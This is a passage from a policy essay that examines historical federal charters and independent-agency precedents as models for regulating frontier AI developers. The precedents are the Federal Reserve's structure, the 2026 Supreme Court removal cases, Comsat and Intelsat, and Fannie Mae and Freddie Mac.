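| C | The Board in Washington | Representatives of the public who meet the Class B rule and own no bank stock |

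The member banks therefore elect two-thirds of the directors, but the Board supervises the Reserve Banks and must approve their choice of president. Since 2010, Class A directors have had no vote on that choice.

Congress originally put the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller on the Board, alongside five members whom the U.S. president appointed for ten years and could remove only for cause. It took the two officials off the Board in the 1930s. The Board now has seven governors with fourteen-year terms. They set interest rate policy with five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents, so people whom no U.S. president appointed vote on a central question of economic policy.

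This arrangement brings in bankers' knowledge, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised his company, until Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Federal Reserve policy keeps directors out of decisions about supervising particular banks, so his seat may not have affected his company's supervision, but it still gave the public a reason to doubt the supervisor. The problem would be worse in AI, because each of a handful of frontier developers would have far more influence over a shared board than one bank among thousands has.

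The Reserve Banks' charters originally ran for twenty years, like those of the two Banks of the United States, and would have expired in 1934. In an act of February 25, 1927, Congress let the Reserve Banks continue until it dissolved them or they forfeited their franchises by breaking the law. EconBiz's *National banking under the Federal Reserve System* lists the act among the amendments to section 4. Congress acted seven years early, in good economic times. If it had waited, the vote would have followed the banking collapse of 1933, for which many people blamed the Federal Reserve. Deciding early avoids a crisis at the deadline but gives up the chance to judge the institution on its full record.

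### How banks escaped their reserve requirements

Membership became expensive when interest rates rose. Members had to keep part of their customers' deposits as cash or in a Federal Reserve account that paid no interest. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a bank with $10 million in such an account gave up about $1 million a year. Many states let their banks meet reserve requirements with government bonds, which paid interest, or with balances they already kept at other banks.

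From 1970 to 1979 the number of member banks fell from about 5,800 to about 5,400, although the total number of commercial banks grew. Their share of bank deposits fell from about 80 percent to about 70 percent. State banks left by giving notice, and national banks left by converting to state charters. The forfeiture clause could not stop the national banks because they were giving up their national charters anyway. The Federal Reserve feared losing control of the money supply, and it lowered some reserve requirements partly to keep its members.

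Congress solved the problem with the Monetary Control Act of 1980, which applied reserve requirements to all depository institutions, including savings banks and credit unions, whether or not they were members. A bank could still give up its membership, but it would still have to hold reserves. Institutions that had never been members got eight years to adjust. Congress also anticipated that members would hurry to leave, so a bank that had left after July 1, 1979, while the bill was still under debate, had to hold reserves as if it had stayed. In return, all institutions subject to the requirements could borrow from the Federal Reserve and buy its payment services.

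Companies can escape a duty that depends on their status by giving up the status. A developer could not give up Pramila Jayapal's compulsory AI charter and keep operating in the United States. But a company that surrendered its charter and stopped selling AI might still hold dangerous model weights, which it could sell or send abroad. Congress should therefore require anyone who holds the weights to secure them, with or without a charter. It could also copy the 1979 cutoff, so that a developer could not avoid the law by reorganizing while Congress debated it.

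### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress might want to protect the leaders of Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Authority from presidential pressure. For most of the twentieth century, it would have done this by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved that design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

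In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him.

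Roberts identified three executive powers at the FTC. It makes rules with the force of law, it investigates companies and decides cases against them itself, and it sues on behalf of the United States. An AI charter agency would need most of these powers, because it would have to define a high-risk system, decide whether a developer had broken its charter, and take companies to court. A rule against dismissing its leaders would therefore almost certainly be unconstitutional.

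Supporters of independence argue that Congress gave these commissions broad powers only because no president would control them. Roberts replied that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. He also argued that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge. That argument is reasonable for decisions whose results voters can see, but weaker for preventing rare disasters, because lax supervision of AI could go unnoticed until something went badly wrong.

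### *Trump v. Cook*

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had lied on mortgage documents before joining the Board. She denies it. A trial court kept her in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as the Slaughter decision, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let the president remove Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Roberts held that Cook was entitled to know the evidence against her and to answer it before the president decided. He also held that courts can review whether the president has sufficient cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. Otherwise a president could use any mistake as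 a pretext to appoint someone more agreeable.

The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors, but the Court addressed the question in response to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas and upheld the protection. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which no president controlled, and concluded that the founding generation had accepted a central bank free of political control.

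This is a narrow foundation. Thomas objected that the two Banks, unlike the Federal Reserve, had no regulatory role. Andrew Jackson also showed how much a president could do to the Second Bank without dismissing its directors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the Slaughter case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

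The ruling did not settle whether Cook would keep her job, because it left the president free to try again with a proper procedure. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Trump set up a committee in October to investigate her. Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is now due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). So even the country's best-protected regulator can spend more than a year fighting to keep one of its leaders.

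Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that the Supreme Court did not say whether the protection against dismissal by a president also covers the heads of the Reserve Banks. A 2019 Justice Department analysis concluded that the Board could dismiss them without cause. Private ownership of the Reserve Banks may therefore give them less independence than it appears to.

### How independent could an AI regulator be?

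Congress could not avoid the problem by having the Federal Reserve grant AI charters. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal given their existing powers, but warned in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Copying the Reserve Banks' private ownership would not be enough either, because Roberts relied on the history of central banking, which dates to the 1790s, and AI regulation has no such history.

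If Congress protected the Authority's leaders from removal anyway, the Court would probably strike down the protection and leave the rest of the law in place, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. The president would then control powers that some members of Congress had supported only because the Authority would be independent of him. Congress could write into the law that certain powers lapse if the protection is struck down, but it would risk losing the safety rules as well.

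Some weaker safeguards are still available. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. On a board divided between the parties, a supermajority rule could force the president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. But a president who can dismiss members could leave the board unable to act. Developers would then have to wait if they needed the board's approval to release a model, but the board could not stop them if they were free to release models unless it objected. Congress should require approval for the most dangerous systems, even though this would sometimes delay safe ones.

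Congress could also copy the rule for the Comptroller of the Currency, whom the president may dismiss only after giving the Senate his reasons. This would make it harder to hide a dismissal meant to protect a particular company, though it would not prevent the dismissal. A private self-regulatory board under government oversight could also provide independence.

The most promising option is to separate testing from enforcement. In the Slaughter decision, the Supreme Court distinguished executive power from investigating and informing, which can assist Congress in its work. Congress could therefore set up an independent office to test AI models and report back, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal programs. The president's appointees would still decide whether to grant or revoke a charter, but they would find it harder to ignore a failed test that Congress and the public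 had seen. The office would be harder to defend in court if a failed test automatically blocked a release, because its findings would then bind private companies. It would also need a legal right to examine the models, and the executive branch might have to enforce that right if a developer refused.

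## Comsat, the chartered satellite company

Congress has also tried to guide a private company by letting the president choose some of its directors. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a for-profit company that would build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Comsat is the closest American precedent for chartering a company around a new strategic technology. It did its main job quickly, but the president's directors seem to have contributed little to its success.

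### Public, private or mixed ownership

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which already handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite system. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race. He also wanted to reach poor countries, where the two powers were competing for influence. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve those countries, because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

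Congress received three rival bills early in 1962. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma wanted the telecommunications carriers to own the system. The FCC had already endorsed that approach, reasoning that only one system would be economical and that the carriers had the money and foreign partners to run it. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted the government to own it. His supporters pointed out that taxpayers had paid for much of the research. They also expected AT&T to dominate a private system and neglect new technology to protect its investment in old equipment.

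Kennedy proposed a private company that both the carriers and the public would own. According to Shifflet's *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (1985), Kennedy argued that the government was creating a monopoly and could not in good conscience reserve it for a few existing companies.

Kefauver and a small group of allies filibustered Kennedy's bill in the Senate. On August 14 the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time since 1927 that it had voted to cut off a filibuster. It passed the bill three days later, and Kennedy signed it on August 31. Shifflet thinks Congress overlooked good arguments on both sides in its hurry to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

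### The terms of the 1962 Act

Comsat was a corporation under District of Columbia law, and the Act stated that it was not a government agency. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces the ownership rules in *III-Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*. After the initial share sale, carriers could together hold no more than half of the voting stock, and no other shareholder could hold more than 10 percent. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three to three-year terms with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not choose all six of the carriers' directors.

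The Act divided oversight among several parts of the government:

| Who | Main powers and duties |
|---|---|
| President | Appoint three directors, coordinate the national satellite program, supervise relations with foreign governments |
| NASA | Launch Comsat's satellites at the company's expense, cooperate in research, advise the FCC on technology |
| FCC | Regulate Comsat's rates, license its ground stations, ensure competitive purchasing and fair access for carriers |
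| State Department | Advise Comsat on foreign policy during its negotiations abroad |
| Attorney General | Sue Comsat over conduct contrary to the Act |
| Congress | Receive yearly reports, amend or repeal the Act |

The Attorney General's power was unusually broad. Under section 403, which appears in JAXA's *IV-Miscellaneous*, he could go to court if Comsat broke the Act, neglected its duties under it, or followed policies "inconsistent with the policy and purposes" that Congress had declared. He could also sue over a threatened violation. A judge could then order Comsat to stop, but the Act had no procedure for revoking the charter, so Congress would have had to repeal the law to do that.

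An AI charter law could usefully copy the power to sue before any harm occurs, but it would need clearer duties. Comsat's purposes included serving "national objectives" and contributing to "world peace and understanding", and a judge would struggle to decide whether a business plan fell short of those.

Congress did use its power to amend the Act. The telephone company ITT sold 716,250 Comsat shares in 1968, which reduced the carriers' holding to about 38 percent, according to COMSAT (1969). The carriers still had six board seats, the same number as the other shareholders, who now owned far more of the company. In March 1969 Congress tied the carriers' number of seats to their holding, which at 38 percent entitled them to four. Comsat had asked for the change, so we cannot infer from it how easily Congress could have imposed an amendment the company opposed.

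### What the presidential directors did

Lee Loevinger, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1962, believed that he had suggested the presidential directors to break a deadlock in Congress. The carriers, the public shareholders and the government would each be represented on the board. He said this more than twenty years later, in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), and admitted that his memory of the period was patchy. If the seats were mainly a way to win votes in Congress, that would help explain why the Act does not say what the directors were supposed to do.

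President Johnson chose as directors Frederic Donner, chairman of General Motors; George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation; and Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. The Senate confirmed them on September 30, 1964 (Senate Committee on Commerce, *Sundry Nominations*, 1966). Kerr soon resigned, and Johnson nominated another university president to replace him. After Meany's death, President Carter nominated another AFL-CIO officer (Carter, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue*, 1980). By 1987, a former White House aide who worked for the drug company Pfizer held one of the seats (Reagan Library, 1987). Presidents seem to have used the seats more to give prominent groups and people a place on the board than to supervise the company.

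It was unclear from the start whether these directors owed their loyalty to the company or to the government. Herman Schwartz examined their position in a 1965 Harvard Law Review article, *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation*. Under ordinary corporation law, directors must be loyal to the company and its shareholders, whoever appoints them. Yet Loevinger thought the presidential directors represented the government's interest. If one of them had voted for an unprofitable link to a poor country because the State Department wanted it, shareholders could have accused him of neglecting their interests. He could have replied that the Act directed Comsat to pay attention to such countries.

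Young Conaway (2017), a publication of a Delaware law firm, argues that government directors are bad for their colleagues and for investors, partly because they may hold down the share price. That is a fair warning to investors, but it does not settle whether the public should want such directors. A director who delays a dangerous product might well lower the share price while doing the job the government appointed him to do.

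The Act gave the presidential directors no staff of their own and no duty to report to the president. They depended largely on papers prepared by Comsat's managers, and a director who passed confidential plans to the White House would have risked breaching his duty to the company. Their seats should still have kept them well informed, because the board controlled Comsat closely for years. Comsat began with almost no employees, so its first directors ran the company themselves. Until about 1979, managers needed the board's approval to spend more than $100,000, as Jerome Breslow, the corporate secretary, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984).

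It is hard to identify a decision that the presidential directors changed. Breslow described a board that worked by consensus and put off a vote when a member had doubts. In one of the few recorded exceptions, a Comsat executive on the board objected to a joint venture with IBM. Quiet persuasion would leave little trace in the minutes, so the presidential directors may have had more influence than the record suggests. Loevinger himself came to doubt that any such arrangement could protect a particular interest for long, and called the idea "completely wrong".

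The carriers' directors had a clearer interest and more power. AT&T was Comsat's largest shareholder and largest customer, and its undersea cables competed with Comsat's satellites. Comsat needed AT&T's help because the carriers had all the customers and AT&T could persuade foreign telephone administrations to take the new company seriously. The board set up a committee to check that contracts with the carriers were fair to Comsat. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's former president, told the COMSAT History Project that when the board discussed how to enter the domestic satellite business, the carriers' directors stayed out of the detailed discussions.

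The FCC eventually did more than the president's directors to end this conflict of interest. In late 1972 it told AT&T to sell its Comsat stock if it wanted a larger part in domestic satellites, and AT&T sold the stock the following year. The FCC could deny AT&T that larger part, while each presidential director had only one of the board's fifteen votes.

Pramila Jayapal's framework would reserve AI board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Congress could avoid Comsat's confusion by stating that these directors may put public safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders. It could also give them the right to see safety test results, hire their own experts and report a danger to the regulator without the board's permission. The right to report would probably matter more than their votes, since the other directors could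 outvote them. The company might respond by excluding them from sensitive discussions, as Nicholas Biddle did with the government's directors at the Second Bank. They should therefore also have the right to sit on any committee that handles safety.

### Early Bird and Intelsat

Comsat raised $200 million from its first stock sale in 1964, half of it from the carriers. That August the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat, an international organization that would own the satellites, and made Comsat its manager. Comsat had already ordered a satellite from Hughes Aircraft, based on a design Hughes had developed for NASA. The satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone circuits or one black-and-white television channel, according to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*. In 1969,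 seven years after the Act, Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The choice of satellite had political effects. AT&T had been working on lower-orbit satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Early Bird stayed above one point on the equator, so a simpler station could use it. That made the network affordable for more countries, and Intelsat grew from 19 members in 1964 to 109 in 1983.

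Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which was at first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes. New members could dilute that share only to 50.5 percent, so the United States would always have a veto. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent of the votes beyond those of the United States. The European members could supply that, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent. After sixty days without agreement, some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only 8.5 percent. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

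The allies had accepted American control on condition that everyone would renegotiate the terms later. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. By the late 1990s, Comsat owned only about a fifth of Intelsat.

### The end of Comsat's monopoly

Comsat's charter stated a public purpose, but that did not keep its managers focused on it. As Comsat lost control of Intelsat, it looked for other business. It joined IBM and the insurer Aetna in a domestic satellite company and bought an environmental consulting firm. Breslow explains that regulation limited what Comsat could earn from its monopoly, and managers hoped for better returns elsewhere. Shifflet likewise attributes the expansion to the profit motive and to Congress's failure to foresee how fast the industry would grow. The FCC worried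 that the new ventures would distract Comsat from Intelsat, or that Comsat would subsidize them with monopoly income, and in 1980 it proposed splitting the company in two.

The monopoly came under attack in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international satellite systems would serve the national interest, and a competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. PanAmSat also sued Comsat under the antitrust laws, but in 1991 a federal appeals court held that Comsat was immune from such claims when it acted as the American representative in Intelsat. American carriers still had to buy access to Intelsat through Comsat until 1999, when the FCC let them deal with Intelsat directly.

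Congress ended the arrangement with the ORBIT Act of March 2000, which repealed the limits on who could own Comsat and required Intelsat to become a private company, which it did in 2001. In 1998, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin had agreed to buy Comsat for about $2.7 billion, but the 1962 Act prevented it from taking full control. Lockheed Martin bought 49 percent in 1999 and the rest in August 2000.

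Comsat kept some of its privileges for sixteen years after the government decided to allow competition. Intelsat caused part of the delay because its members had their own investments to protect. But Congress had also given Comsat no expiry date, and a company with valuable privileges will lobby to keep them. If Congress gave AI developers privileges in return for safety duties, it should decide in advance when to review those privileges.

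### Forethought's proposal for an international AI project

Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, sees Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. Earlier writers mostly used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. Forethought argues that Intelsat fits better in one respect, because AGI would mainly have commercial uses.

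Forethought's central argument is that the United States chose to share control although it could have built a satellite system alone. Sharing won it prestige and the cooperation of countries whose permission it needed for ground stations. Its allies gained access to the technology and a say in how the system developed. Interim agreements between a few countries also let the project begin within two years of the 1962 Act by postponing harder questions. Forethought argues that governments should consider this design if they want an international AGI project, but does not claim that such a project is desirable.

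The design borrows Comsat's role as well as Intelsat's voting rules. Congress authorized Comsat, a private company, to represent the country abroad, and Comsat managed the project and hired competing manufacturers to do the engineering. An AI version of Comsat could hire existing developers instead of moving their researchers into a government laboratory.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adds some details, though its author describes it as unfinished. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. With the nine founders the note suggests, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. All founders would hold switches that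 could shut down the project's data centers, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

The largest difference from Comsat is that this ban would apply to an existing industry. In 1962 there was no commercial satellite industry, so Congress could create a monopoly without closing anyone's business. Several American companies already train frontier models, and the ban would force them to stop or work for the project. A domestic charter system like Jayapal's would instead leave several developers competing, so the government could not steer the technology by appointing a few directors to one board.

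The government also controlled the only American rockets that could put Comsat's satellites into orbit. NASA could in effect stop a project by declining to launch it, even if Comsat's board had approved it. AI developers don't depend on the government in this way, since they mostly use privately owned chips and data centers and have paid for most of their own research. Requiring federal approval before a release would give the government a similar power to block projects, though not models used only internally.

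Finally, Congress created Comsat to get a satellite network as soon as practicable, not to prevent a disaster. Shareholders, carriers and the government all stood to gain from a working network. Comsat's speed is therefore poor evidence that a chartered company would slow down for safety when its shareholders would lose money by waiting.

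## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Like Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are privately owned companies that Congress created for a public purpose. They buy home loans from lenders, who can then lend the money again. They are government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), whose federal charters give them privileges ordinary companies lack. In September 2008, when both were close to collapse, the government took control of them, and it has since put in about $191 billion to keep them solvent. No other federal charters have cost the public so much. The companies had lobbied for years to keep their regulator weak, and the regulator could not revoke their charters.

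### From government corporation to private company

The federal government founded Fannie Mae in 1938, during the Depression, when few private investors would buy mortgages. In 1954 the Federal National Mortgage Association Charter Act gave it mixed ownership. The Treasury held preferred stock, and lenders had to buy common stock when they sold Fannie Mae their loans.

In 1968, Congress moved Fannie Mae's subsidized work to a new agency, Ginnie Mae, and sold the rest of the company to private shareholders, mainly for budgetary reasons. New accounting rules were about to count Fannie Mae's loan purchases as federal spending, and President Johnson was already under pressure over the cost of the Vietnam War. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Fannie and Freddie*, Fannie Mae made a final payment of $216 million to the Treasury in May 1970. The sale took Fannie Mae's debts off the government's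 books, but the company kept its federal charter.

Two months later Congress created Freddie Mac to buy loans from savings and loan associations. Freddie Mac bundled the loans into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors a share of borrowers' repayments, and guaranteed investors' payments if borrowers defaulted. Its shares began trading publicly in 1989. By the 1990s both companies were selling these securities and holding large portfolios of mortgages.

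### What the charters gave and required

Lucas and Phaup, in *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), list the main privileges:

| Privilege | Benefit to the companies |
|---|---|
| Exemption from state and local income taxes | Lower costs |
| Exemption from registering securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission | No registration fees, less disclosure |
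| Credit line of up to $2.25 billion each at the Treasury | A sign that the government would help |
| Use of the Federal Reserve as fiscal agent | Cheaper handling of their securities |
| Federally chartered banks may hold their debt without limit | More buyers for their bonds |

In return, the companies had to support the mortgage market throughout the country, in good times and bad. They could not lend directly to home buyers, and could buy loans only up to a limit ($275,000 for a single-family home in 2001). From 1992, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also set goals for the share of their business that served people with low and moderate incomes. The main goal rose from 42 percent in 1997 to 56 percent in 2008. The president appointed five of the eighteen directors at each company, much as he did at Comsat, until George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004.

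The duty to support the mortgage market was too vague for an official to measure. The housing goals were precise, but they were based on how many loans of a certain kind the companies bought, and a company could meet them by taking more risk. Neither charter had an expiry date.

### How the implied guarantee worked

No law promised that the government would pay the companies' debts, and their prospectuses stated that it did not guarantee them. Investors expected it to pay anyway, a belief known as an implied guarantee. The privileges in the charters encouraged this belief, since Congress was unlikely to let banks hold unlimited amounts of a risky bond. Earlier rescues also supported it. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report on the crisis, describes how the government had rescued Fannie Mae in the early 1980s and the Farm Credit System, another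 GSE, a few years later.

Fannie Mae's figures for 1999 show how it profited from this belief. Its mortgages earned 7.08 percent on average and its debt cost 6.18 percent. Shareholders supplied only about 3 percent of its funds, so it would finance $100 billion of mortgages with $3 billion of their money and $97 billion of debt. The mortgages would earn $7.08 billion a year and the debt would cost $5.99 billion. The remaining $1.09 billion is a return of 36 percent on the shareholders' $3 billion, before running costs, bad loans and taxes.

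If investors expected no rescue, they might charge 0.4 percentage points more, which is close to CBO's estimate of the companies' advantage, and insist that shareholders put in $8 billion. Interest on the other $92 billion would be $6.05 billion, leaving $1.03 billion, and the return would fall to about 13 percent. Most of the difference comes from how little money shareholders put in when investors expect a rescue. Lenders would not normally accept so little in a company that owned only 30-year mortgages.

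Each additional mortgage added to the companies' profit, so they had good reason to grow. Their combined debt rose from $154 billion in 1990 to nearly $1.1 trillion in 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in a letter to Congress that the companies were in effect choosing the size of their own subsidy, because it depended on how much debt they issued. Investors remained so confident in the companies that, just before the takeover in 2008, they could still borrow at less than one percentage point above the Treasury's rate.

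### How much of the subsidy reached home buyers

Lucas and Phaup estimated that the subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was worth $10.6 billion in 2000. Home buyers received $6.7 billion of it through lower interest rates, and the companies' shareholders and other stakeholders kept $3.9 billion, or 37 percent. The subsidy lowered mortgage rates by about 0.25 percentage points, which would save a borrower roughly $500 in the first year of a $200,000 loan.

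The subsidy grew with the companies. According to the real estate news service Inman (2004), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put it at $23 billion for 2003, including the share of the Federal Home Loan Banks, a related group of GSEs. Borrowers received $13.6 billion of that, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept $6.3 billion. These figures assume that the companies would not replace their new debt when the mortgages behind it matured. If they did, as they always had, the total would exceed $46 billion, according to CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*.

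The companies replied that investors accepted lower interest on their bonds partly because the bonds were easy to trade, which the companies credited to their own efficiency. Lucas and Phaup conceded that their estimate would be too high if this were true, but they had compared the companies with large banks that also worked to make their debt easy to trade.

Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, reached a harsher conclusion in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005). He estimated that the companies lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points, or $140 in the first year of the same loan. He valued the subsidy over its whole future rather than for a single year. In the first version of the study, from December 2003, he put the total at $119 billion to $164 billion, of which shareholders kept $50 billion to $97 billion. The subsidy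 accounted for much of the companies' market value.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what rates would have been without the companies, which nobody could observe. In *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Cochran and England (2001) estimated that the GSEs had on the whole benefited the housing market. But both CBO and Passmore found that shareholders kept a large part of a subsidy meant for home buyers. The subsidy also gave the companies much to lose if Congress changed their charters, and money to spend on preventing such changes.

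### The regulator Congress created in 1992

In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) inside HUD to check that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were financially sound. The companies paid for the agency, but Congress had to approve its budget every year. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, notes that bank regulators did not need such approval. The companies could therefore weaken their regulator by lobbying the legislators who controlled its budget.

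Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $174 million on lobbyists in ten years, according to CNN (2008). ProPublica reports that only the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association spent more over the same period, and that much of the two companies' lobbying never appeared in public filings. In 2006, Freddie Mac paid $11.7 million to 52 outside lobbyists and consultants. Supporters of a stronger regulator brought bills before Congress several times from 2000 on, but none became law until the companies were near collapse.

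Congress had also written low capital requirements into the 1992 law. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Banks had to hold 4 percent against mortgages, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed 2.5 percent for mortgages they owned and 0.45 percent for mortgages they only guaranteed (House Oversight Committee Republicans, 2012). For $1 billion of loans, a bank needed $40 million, while a GSE that guaranteed the same loans needed $4.5 million, which losses of half a percent would use up.

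OFHEO also lacked receivership power, which lets a bank regulator take over a failed bank and sell it or wind it up. It could put a company into conservatorship, which means running it until it recovers, but it had no money to do so. James Lockhart, who became OFHEO's director in May 2006, asked Congress for receivership power, control over capital and growth, and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. OFHEO described its own regulatory framework as "relatively weak" in its report on that year's work. By then the two companies owned or guaranteed 40 percent of American mortgages.

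### The special examination of Fannie Mae

OFHEO could still investigate, and after Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had misstated its profits, the agency began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. OFHEO (2006) found that employees had manipulated earnings from 1998 to 2004 so that senior executives would receive bonuses. In 1998, for example, falling interest rates led many homeowners to repay their loans early, which should have caused Fannie Mae to record about $400 million in expenses. It put off half of that amount to later years, which raised earnings per share to almost exactly the level that triggered the largest bonuses. Franklin Raines, the chief executive, received more than $90 million from 1998 to 2003, and over $52 million of that depended on earnings per share.

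Inman (2006) reported that Fannie Mae expected to correct its past profits by as much as $11 billion. The final correction was $6.3 billion. Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty to OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission and agreed to limit the size of its portfolio. Both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had to hold 30 percent more capital than the legal minimum while they repaired their accounts.

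In the full report of its examination, OFHEO found that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked to keep the agency poorly funded and dependent on the annual budget vote, so that it would have to rely on the company for information and expertise. They had also arranged for members of Congress to request an investigation of OFHEO while it was examining the company. OFHEO had an interest in blaming others for its weakness, having missed the manipulation for years, but its examiners had the company's internal documents, and the budget fights were public record.

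### The collapse of 2008

House prices began to fall in 2006, and by late 2007 most private buyers of mortgages had left the market. Officials needed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep buying. The companies owned or guaranteed about $5.3 trillion of mortgages on $71 billion of capital, a ratio of 75 to 1. A prudent supervisor would have required them to shrink or raise more capital, but shrinking would have deepened the housing slump.

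The managers saw that this gave them leverage. In March 2008 Fannie Mae's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, suggested to a colleague that OFHEO might lower the extra capital requirement without the company giving anything up. He called it "a time game" that depended on whether the government needed the company before the company ran out of capital. Two weeks later OFHEO cut the requirement from 30 to 20 percent in exchange for a loose promise to raise new capital. Lockhart had called the idea "perverse" in an email to the Treasury and both companies. Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion, but Freddie Mac raised nothing.

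In July Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The FHFA has most of the powers Lockhart had wanted, including receivership and control over capital, and it charges the companies fees without waiting for Congress to approve its budget. The Act also let the Treasury invest in the companies. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson compared this power to a "bazooka" and told senators that if he had it, he would be unlikely to need it.

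He used it within six weeks. In late August the FHFA told both companies in writing that they were adequately capitalized, relying on figures their managers had certified. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, who were seeing the books for the first time, found them close to insolvent. Fannie Mae waited until a borrower was two years behind before writing off a loan, while banks had to do so after 180 days. The quarterly safety certificates that AI executives would sign under Pramila Jayapal's plan could be just as misleading unless regulators tested the models themselves.

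On September 6, 2008, the FHFA put both companies into conservatorship. Their boards agreed because they had little choice, and both chief executives lost their jobs. One of them, Fannie Mae's Daniel Mudd, complained that the regulator had gone from giving no warnings to taking over the company. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission read the examination reports and largely agreed with him. Earlier reports had raised concerns about credit risk but contained nothing as severe as the final criticism.

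The companies lost $229 billion between January 2008 and September 2010. The Treasury eventually paid about $120 billion to Fannie Mae and $72 billion to Freddie Mac. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but the government honored its implied guarantee and bondholders lost nothing. The companies have since paid the Treasury about $301 billion in dividends, which is more than it put in, but taxpayers had carried an enormous risk for decades without being compensated for it.

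### Charters that survive failure

Only Congress can revoke or terminate the companies' charters. If the FHFA puts one of the companies into receivership, the 2008 Act expressly forbids the receiver to do so. The FHFA must instead create a temporary company that takes over the charter and much of the business, and new investors can later buy that company.

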